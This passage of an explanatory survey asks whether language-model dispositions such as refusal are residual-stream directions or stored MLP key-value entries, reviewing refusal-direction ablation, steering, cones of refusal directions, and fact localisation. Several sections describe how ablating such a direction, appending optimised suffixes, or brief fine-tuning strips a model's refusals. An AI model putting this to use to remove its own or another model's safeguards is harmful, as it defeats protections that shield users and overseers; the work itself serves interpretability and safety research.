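# Residual-stream directions and MLP memories as accounts of refusal, sycophancy and persona in language models

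## How transformer layers write to the residual stream, and what a disposition is

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have dispositions, which are tendencies that last across conversations. They refuse some requests, often defer to users who are mistaken (sycophancy), and keep a character (a persona). Much of this comes from post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant.

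There are two accounts of what a disposition is inside the network. In the first, it is a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the space of the model's running internal state, to which many components contribute. In the second, the model retrieves it from keys and values in its MLP layers, the feed-forward parts of the network, much as it might retrieve the capital of France. Both accounts rely on the same few mechanisms.

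### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token, and then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their description of the transformer around this running sum, the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the update, in the notation that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use, is

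$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Attention comes first and takes in every position up to $i$. Its several heads work in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP layer comes second and takes in only position $i$. So any information in the last token's residual stream about a request made ten words earlier must have come through an attention head, even if an MLP layer later did most of the processing.

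A component "reads" the stream when it takes it as input, and its "write" is what it adds. Since the layers only add, the final state is the embedding plus the outputs of every head and MLP. The model multiplies that sum by one last matrix to score each possible next token, so the scores also split into one contribution per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. However, transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so this split is strictly linear only if one holds that factor constant.

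Many components also write to the same stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have already written to the stream for every dimension it has. Almost any direction will therefore receive a small contribution from almost every component, so a long list of contributors is weak evidence that a disposition is spread across many components. The size of the contributions and the effect of removing them matter more.

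### An MLP layer as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP layer in a form that makes the second account natural. Leaving out bias terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Each $i$ indexes one neuron. Its key vector $k_i$ holds its input weights, and the dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the stream resembles the key. The function $f$, a non-linearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, converts this dot product into the neuron's firing strength. The firing strength multiplies the value vector $v_i$, which holds the neuron's output weights. The layer adds up these scaled value vectors and writes the total to the stream.

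Earlier research on neural networks with explicit memories used almost the same expression, $\mathrm{softmax}(xK^{\top})V$, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of the stored values. The only difference is that softmax forces the weights in the blend to sum to one, while the MLP layer does not. The MLP layer also blends many values at once. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They also found that individual keys respond to text patterns people can recognise. The empirical case for stored dispositions starts from this finding.

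Current models use a gated MLP (SwiGLU), in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and its activation is the product of the two readings. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that the MLP's output is still a sum of value vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation. The activation can now be negative, so a neuron can add its value vector to the residual stream on one input and subtract it on another.

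None of this settles where dispositions are, because the formula holds for any MLP layer of this shape, even one with random weights. Every value vector also has a direction in residual-stream space.

### Finding a direction and testing it

A toy model illustrates the methods. Its residual stream holds two numbers at each token, and its single layer has one attention head and three ReLU neurons. At the last token, the stream is (3, 5) and (5, 5) for two harmful prompts, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) for two harmless ones. The model refuses whenever a quantity defined below exceeds 4.

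Difference-in-means subtracts one average from the other, giving $r$ = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation is its dot product with $\hat{r}$, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In the toy example, this projection determines refusal. It is 7.0 for the harmful prompt at (5, 5) and 2.0 for the harmless one at (2, 1).

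Steering adds the direction. The harmless activation (2, 1) plus $r$ becomes (5, 5), its projection rises to 7.0, and the model refuses an innocent request. Ablation of a direction takes the projection out:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

For (5, 5) this gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero, and the refusal goes away. Both harmless prompts have projections above zero, so ablation has moved the harmful activation to a point that no prompt in the toy example produced, rather than making it an ordinary harmless one.

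Real models have many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then took the difference between the two averages at each layer and at each of several token positions after the instruction. They kept the candidate that, on separate prompts, best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added. They added it at one layer and ablated it at all of them. This selection step means they chose the direction for its effect on behaviour as well as for separating the two sets of prompts.

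A direction that detects a condition need not control the behaviour that goes with it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave Gemma 2-2B-it, a two-billion-parameter open model from Google, questions about real and invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more, the opposite of what one would want from a direction that marks invented names. The paper is a preprint and its steering tests are mostly on this one model, but a single clear case is enough to establish the point.

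*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a random direction as a control. It compares completions with no intervention, with a fitted direction ablated and with a random direction ablated. Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one split of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained, so changed wording alone is not evidence that a direction carries the behaviour. Ablating the fitted direction changed every completion and left 9 cases of the behaviour in the first split and 5 in the second, which suggests that this direction carried most of the behaviour but not all of it.

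We have not yet explained where the direction comes from. The table shows what each component of the toy model writes along $\hat{r}$ for one harmful and one harmless prompt. Neuron A has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 1.5). Neuron B has the key (0, 0.5) and the value (1, 0). Neuron C has the key (−1, 0) and does not activate on either prompt.

| Component | Output, harmful prompt | Projection | Output, harmless prompt | Projection |
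|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Attention head | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (0, −0.5) | −0.4 |
| Neuron A | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (1, 1.5) | 1.8 |
| Neuron B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron C | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Sum | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

Neuron A makes the largest write, but patching ranks the head above it. Patching a component means replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another, then recomputing everything downstream. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of an MLP output that, when patched in from another prompt, flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France". In the toy example, patching the head's output from the harmless run into the harmful run changes what the neurons read from (2, 2) to (1, −0.5). They fire less, and the projection drops from 7.0 to 2.0. The head accounts for the entire gap between the prompts, contributing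 2.6 through its own write and 2.4 through the neurons that read it. Patching neuron A in the same way only lowers the projection to 5.2, and the model still refuses.

Ablating neuron A, by setting its output to zero, lowers the projection to 3.4, and now the refusal disappears. This result is the opposite of the earlier one because neuron A writes 1.8 even on the harmless prompt, and zeroing removes that as well. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component, or adding noise to it, can push a model away from its normal activations. Replacing the output with one from another prompt, or with an average over many prompts, is a gentler test.

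The result of activation patching also depends on whether one restores activations in a corrupted run or corrupts them in a healthy one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through a small circuit in which a head reads the word "Nobel" and feeds a neuron that also reads "Peace". Restoring the neuron's activation in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so the neuron is sufficient. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word embeddings in a healthy run breaks the behaviour, so all of these are necessary. An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would credit the neuron alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that some other set of components might have been just as sufficient. A successful restoring patch therefore shows one way to control the behaviour, but may not identify the mechanism behind it.

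### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in one way across many different inputs. A fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, affects only a small family of prompts, mostly rewordings of one question, and a model that lost it would get little else wrong. A tendency to refuse, by contrast, affects requests about weapons, fraud and stolen passwords, even when they share no content words. Deference to the user likewise affects answers about both arithmetic and film criticism. Dispositions still depend on the input, so a model disposed to refuse will answer harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

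In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use a definition from psychology, in which dispositions are the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. To measure dispositions by behavior, they gave 25 models about 2,300 scenarios, each asking for advice on a choice between two opposed courses of action, and recorded which course each model recommended. The models' self-descriptions predicted their advice poorly. Many models described themselves as thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive option.

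Questionnaire scores can also reflect how a model uses the response scale more than any disposition. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality inventory containing both plain and reversed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second. Models that gave high ratings to one kind of item tended to give high ratings to the other as well. They attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to this bias towards one end of the scale, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in humans. The result concerns personality scores, not refusal, but it is a reason to call a tendency a disposition only if it persists when the items, the framing and the task change.

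Instructions can still shift a disposition a long way. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts, including "utilitarian" and "corporate", and scored the values each pairing displayed. The prompt explained 79 per cent of the variance and the model 21 per cent. *EigenBench* interprets the model's share as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair. But because the prompt explained most of the variance, any account of where a persona resides also has to explain how a line of text can override it.

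### Where the two accounts part

A direction is a pattern in activations, which exist only while the model runs, whereas a memory is a set of weights, which remain stored when it stops. These definitions allow both accounts to be true. In the toy model, for example, neuron A is a stored key with a stored value, and it writes just over half of the refusal projection. The accounts differ on three points that experiments can test.

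If a disposition is a direction that many components write to, attention heads and MLP layers at various depths should all contribute substantially to it, whereas if it is a memory, a limited set of MLP neurons should produce most of it. Activations alone can be misleading, because a component may only pass on or amplify what earlier ones wrote. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by transplanting the weights of single heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and measuring how much of an internal instruction-following signal returned. The likely sources were components in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed the signal. This finding concerns instruction following and may not hold for refusal.

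**A key can be narrow or broad.** It can match something as specific as a mention of one poison, or a feature that all harmful requests share. If refusal comes from thousands of narrow entries with similar value vectors, the memory account explains refusal's breadth as their combined effect, and the refusal direction is merely the direction of their sum. If refusal comes from neurons with broad keys, earlier computation has already separated harmful requests from the rest before any key matches. The neurons would still be keys and values in the algebraic sense, but the comparison with looking up a capital city would be much weaker.

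Whether changing stored entries changes a disposition matters in practice, because developers could confine a model's learning after release to memory layers, which hold a large table of trainable keys and values of which each token reads only a few. Under both accounts, the model's behavior could still change, since a new value vector enters the same residual stream as everything else and can point along the refusal direction or against it. The accounts differ on whether rewriting entries that a few prompts read can alter how the model behaves on the thousands of prompts that never read them.

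## The case that dispositions are directions written by many components

Many interpretability researchers assume that a language model represents a concept by shifting its activations along a fixed direction. They have found directions for truth, sentiment and the language of a text, among others. The first account treats a disposition as another such concept. In this account, many components each add something along the direction, and later layers respond to the total, whichever components supplied it. This would explain why a disposition can appear across unrelated subjects, since requests about different subjects can raise the activations' projection onto the same direction. Refusal is the leading example, but researchers have also fitted directions for sycophancy and persona traits.

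### One direction per model

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They chose one difference-in-means direction per model and measured refusal on 100 harmful and 100 harmless held-out requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

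A damaged model might also stop refusing because it no longer produces sensible text. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic with the direction removed. For all but two models, the scores on these tests stayed within the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the original scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

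The projection also changes with behaviour when nobody intervenes on the activations. Attackers can get a model to answer a harmful request by appending an optimised string of apparent nonsense. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string lowered the projection to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This result comes from one string in one model, but it suggests that the direction is part of how the model normally produces refusals, and not just a way for researchers to control them.

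Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They call the vector a refusal direction because of its effect, but acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead.

### Why removal has to cover every layer

The main argument for many writers starts from the fact that Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but ablated it at all of them. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the final projection is a sum,

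$$x^{(L+1)} \cdot \hat{r} = x^{(1)} \cdot \hat{r} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} \cdot \hat{r} + m^{(l)} \cdot \hat{r} \right),$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$. Adding the direction once puts a fixed amount into this sum, and it stays there unless later layers write against it. Ablating the direction once deletes only what earlier layers have written.

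Suppose four layers write 1, 1, 2 and 3 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. Ablating the direction after the second layer removes the 2 written so far, but the last two layers then add 5, so the model still refuses. If one layer had written the whole 7, a single ablation just after it would have prevented the refusal.

The argument that many components write a direction relies on evidence that the direction must be removed at every layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes removal at every layer as necessary and credits the finding to Arditi and colleagues. Removal at every layer would also work if a single head wrote the entire direction, so only the failure of partial removal is evidence that several components write it.

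That failure still doesn't show how many components write the direction. A late layer might write along it only because it can still read signs of harm elsewhere in the residual stream, and one such layer after each ablation would be enough to restore refusal. Counting the important components requires measuring what each one writes. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found in four models that attention makes the largest single writes, while MLP layers make smaller ones at many depths.

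### The same direction in other languages

Ablating a refusal direction fitted on English prompts also reduces refusals in other languages, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on particular English words. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages, ablated the English direction in models from four families, and counted how often each model complied with 572 harmful requests per language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. They then fitted directions on German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested these in three of the models. Ablating each direction removed nearly all refusals in the other languages in which the models normally refuse, with compliance near or above 90 per cent.

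The refusal directions from different languages were almost parallel, but the distance between harmful and harmless prompts varied by language. On a standard measure of how cleanly two clusters separate, Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two clusters. So a model can have the right direction in a language and still refuse unreliably, because harmful requests don't move its activations far enough along that direction.

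Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1-8B complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2 per cent in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2-9B lowered its compliance in Yoruba from 58 to 28 per cent, while in most other languages compliance fell to zero. The direction therefore has some control over refusal even where post-training has hardly taught the model to refuse.

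These results are evidence against a narrow version of the memory account, in which refusal comes from entries keyed to particular wordings. They are compatible with keys that match a feature common to all the languages, because multilingual models often represent the same content similarly whatever the language, and an MLP neuron can read that shared representation as easily as an attention head can.

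### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

Models also decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer, such as one about an invented person. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question about something invented or otherwise unknowable, a request for something real but sensitive, and a close copy of each that the model should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each answerable copy from those on its partner, then averaging over the sets, gives one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals.

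In six models (three chat models and versions that Son and colleagues had trained further to refuse), the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and half of the way through the network. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a common part of length 0.92 to 0.95. This length is the cosine of half the angle between the two directions, so it follows from their similarity and is not separate evidence. For example, a similarity of 0.79 gives $\sqrt{(1+0.79)/2} \approx 0.95$.

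Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate refused from answered safety prompts, and it was right on 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on knowledge prompts was right on only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50. The safety direction therefore seems to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal share. In the last layers, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" over "yes" and "sure", and a separate component distinguishes lack of information from legal and privacy concerns. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

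That conclusion comes mostly from geometry and classifiers, and the steering results are less consistent. Adding either direction raised refusal strongly in the retrained Llama model, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. Galeone and colleagues' direction for invented names reduced refusal in a smaller Gemma model. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which excluded borderline questions, where the two kinds of refusal might differ most.

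### Eleven directions with one effect

The main empirical objection is that refusal has more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person with a body. In Gemma 2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability.

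Despite this, adding one direction had much the same effect as adding another. Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unsteered model refused half the prompts in each group. The table shows the refusal rate on the harmful prompts after steering, and the share of existing refusals that disappeared when they ablated the direction instead of adding it.

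| Direction fitted on | Refusal rate when added, % (Gemma / Llama / Qwen) | Refusals lost when ablated, % (Gemma / Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 99 / 94 | 1.8 / 14.1 / 12.5 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 / 97 | 0.4 / 19.1 / 6.5 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 88 / 96 | 0.4 / 19.5 / 1.3 |
| Incomplete questions | 92 / 65 / 50 | 0.0 / 17.6 / 1.3 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 98 / 100 / 96 | 4.0 / 32.9 / 73.5 |
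| Prompts from all 11 categories | not reported | 81.1 / 69.5 / 87.1 |

Refusal of harmless prompts rose at almost the same rate, so steering made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing which prompts to refuse. The manner of refusal varied with the direction. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, and the one for incomplete questions produced short statements of confusion.

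The directions may be less uniform than they appear, for two reasons. First, most of the steered models refused nearly everything, which could hide differences between directions that would show at lower refusal rates. However, when Joad and colleagues varied the steering strength, they found that the non-safety directions took effect more gradually but followed the same trade-off. Second, the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen's refusal rate at its starting value of 50 per cent, so "nearly identical" fairly describes most of the directions, but not all.

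However, ablating most single-category directions removed few refusals, whereas ablating a direction fitted on a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70 to 87 per cent. Averaging over categories presumably cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they share. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. A core set of features appeared in many kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few.

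The exact size of the ablation effects is uncertain, because Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the general safety direction made refusal collapse on safety prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 14 per cent in the pooled test. Still, the contrast with the mixed direction is large in all three models. Several directions can each make a model refuse, but a direction fitted on one kind of refusal does not capture everything refusal depends on.

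### Cones and independent directions

A direction found by averaging prompts is only one candidate, and a direct search can find others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that increase refusal when added and remove it when ablated, while leaving answers to harmless prompts intact. They found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, which contains every mixture, without negative amounts, of a few perpendicular basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

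$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The worst directions drawn from a cone became less effective as its dimension increased, and this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models.

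Perpendicular directions don't necessarily represent separate mechanisms. Ablating one direction leaves the projection onto any perpendicular direction unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers read the altered stream and may then write less along both. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference-in-means direction or another direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

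They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if ablating one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this test and still affected refusal, but each had a weaker effect than the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2-2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

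Text appended to a prompt could lower the projection on one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can affect it. This is some evidence against the concern that the optimiser found directions the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that they may have missed other directions, because they trained all of theirs towards the same target answers.

This finding corrects the first account but does not refute it, because five dimensions are very few in a residual stream of 1,536 to 5,120, the sizes in the smallest and largest Qwen models tested. The independent directions are a bigger problem for the claim that many components write the refusal direction. Each direction could be written by its own small set of components, and the long list of contributors to refusal would then be several short lists combined.

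The single-direction result fails in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating a direction fitted at the end of the prompt reversed 4 per cent of refusals on new requests, and ablating one from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed refusal in 88 per cent of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. The paper takes these results as a sign that refusal is a "distributed write".

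That reading may be right, but its supporters can explain either result. If removing one direction eliminates refusal, they can say that many components write to it, and if refusal survives, they can say that the writing is even more distributed. The number of directions cannot decide between the two accounts, because a model could write one direction from a thousand components or five directions from one MLP layer.

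### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations reflect the two at different token positions. They studied harmful requests that Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B answered and harmless ones that the models refused. Activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out these formatting tokens reduced Llama 3's refusal of harmful requests from 96 to 59 per cent.

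Zhao and colleagues fitted a direction at each position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction averaged only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so ordinary steering could not show what each represents.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A model that takes a harmless request to be harmful should say "Certainly", while one that merely tends to decline should say "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model more likely to decline without changing how it represents the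 request.

Arditi and colleagues drew their direction from the formatting tokens, where the decision is already visible. The disposition to refuse should instead mean the link between the model's representation of harm and its representation of refusal, which leads it to refuse requests it represents as harmful. A model without that link could still represent harm accurately.

Zhao and colleagues produced something close to this by training the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the measure of harmfulness inside them hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation. If that representation also held steady while behaviour reversed, the training must have changed how later computation uses it, and an account that equates the disposition with the direction alone would not explain the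 change.

### Control and storage

The main logical objection is that even if every steering experiment succeeds, steering shows that a direction controls behaviour, but not where the model stores the tendency to produce that behaviour. When researchers add a direction, they supply the signal that the model's own components would otherwise have to write. In the toy model, adding $r$ caused a refusal because it pushed the projection past 4. The result would have been the same whether neuron A alone wrote the refusal signal in ordinary runs or every component wrote an equal share.

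Ablating the direction has the same limitation. It shows that refusal depends on the direction, and if the ablation has to be repeated at every layer, it also suggests that more than one component writes to it. It does not identify which weights cause that write in response to a harmful request. They could belong to attention heads that carry signs of harm to the last token, or to MLP neurons with stored keys and values. Many stored entries can therefore write to the same direction, so all the steering results are compatible with the MLP-memory account.

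Even when an edit targets one component instead of the whole residual stream, its success does not by itself show that the component holds the disposition. An earlier result placed truthfulness in 16 attention heads because editing their outputs made a model more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined that result and found that the edit's success did not support the claim. Even the strictest version of the evidence could not single out one head, because several passed the same test. For facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that the places a tracing method marks as important have no relation to the places where edits succeed. The same objection applies to the memory account when its evidence is a successful edit to an MLP layer.

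Supporters of the first account can fairly reply that they set out to explain control, and that a low-dimensional signal shared across languages and reasons for refusing is a substantial finding in itself. But the idea that many components write the signal is a claim about weights, which steering experiments largely don't test.

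## The case that dispositions are stored in MLP keys and values

Steering shows which signal controls a disposition, but not which weights produce it. According to the memory account, those weights are in the MLP layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are a natural place to look for what a model has learned. The early evidence mostly concerned words and facts.

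MLPs could plausibly store dispositions the same way they store facts, because the MLP formula doesn't limit what a key can match or what a value can promote. If one entry makes "Seattle" more likely after a mention of the Space Needle, another could make "sorry" more likely after a request for a weapon. Post-training would then add such entries or strengthen existing ones.

### Three conditions for retrieval

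Since the formula also describes an MLP layer with random weights, "retrieval" has to mean something stricter than fitting the formula. Three conditions seem reasonable. First, the key should be selective, so that the entry fires on inputs related to its content and seldom on others. Second, the value should carry the content, so that what the entry writes favours the answer or behaviour without a later component having to supply it. Third, deleting the entry should remove that content from the model and little else.

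Neither of the toy model's active neurons meets all three. Neuron A writes most of the refusal signal, but it also fires on the harmless prompt, so its key is not selective. Neuron B fires only on the harmful prompt, but removing it lowers the projection from 7.0 to 6.4 and the model still refuses.

An entry can be a single neuron, or it can be a pattern of firing across a whole layer together with the output that pattern produces. The difference matters a great deal for facts.

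### Keys that match text, values that favour words

To find out what keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of their 16-layer model. They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its Wikipedia training text and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes matched at least one pattern.

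In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly about wording. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns were more often about subject matter. One neuron in the last layer responded to sentences that had no obvious wording in common but were all about television programmes. This gives some support to the memory account of dispositions, because whether a model should refuse a request depends more on what the request is about than on its exact words.

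However, the evidence for selective keys comes from each neuron's strongest triggers, so it covers only strong firing. Since a typical input activates so many of a layer's neurons, the average neuron must fire on between a tenth and a half of all inputs. The television neuron, for example, probably fires weakly on much text that has nothing to do with television.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They compared the top-scoring word with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. Among the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 46 had a top-scoring word that came next in at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest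 triggers. One value's top-scoring word was "each", which came next in 68 per cent of the triggers, as in "bees and wasps resemble each".

Some neurons in the upper layers link a pattern in the text to a likely next word. Most show no such link on this test, though the test is strict because it requires a match to one exact word. In at least 68 per cent of examples, the word that a layer's whole output favoured was not the top word of any single value in that layer.

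Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, proposed that values promote concepts, not just particular words. If $e_w$ is the output embedding of word $w$ and neuron $i$ fires with strength $m_i$, adding its write to the stream $x$ gives

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

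The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so each value vector has a fixed ranking of words that it raises or lowers, and the input determines how strongly. Annotators looked for themes among the top 30 words of sampled value vectors. In the 16-layer model, they could assign 55 per cent of the words to a theme, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The top words of one GPT-2 value vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

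The same paper reports an early experiment on something like a disposition. The researchers picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that favour words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their firing strength at a high level, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten vectors picked by an automatic toxicity scorer lowered the share only to 52.7 per cent.

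This suggests that a value can encode the content of a broad tendency. It provides little evidence about retrieval, because fixing the firing strength disconnects the value from its key. Ten values with fixed firing strengths add almost the same vector on every input, so the intervention is a form of steering.

More recently, Ye and colleagues examined whether neurons in current models are still this readable. They compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoder features in five models and found similar scores on all eight of their measures. One measure is how well individual neurons or features predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B, neurons scored 0.876 and autoencoder features 0.879. In Gemma 2-2B, the scores were 0.827 and 0.846.

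Those scores are less impressive given that the controls, untrained versions of the models with random weights, scored 0.837 and 0.798. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons for each token, these reproduced 24 per cent of the variance in the layer's output in Llama and 16 per cent in Gemma. A person may be able to label many of the neurons in these models, but the layer's output depends mostly on neurons outside the top ten.

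### Locating a fact and rewriting it

The best evidence that MLP layers store anything specific concerns facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with a kind of patching they call causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran the prompt again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one clean activation at a time, to see which ones recovered the answer "Seattle".

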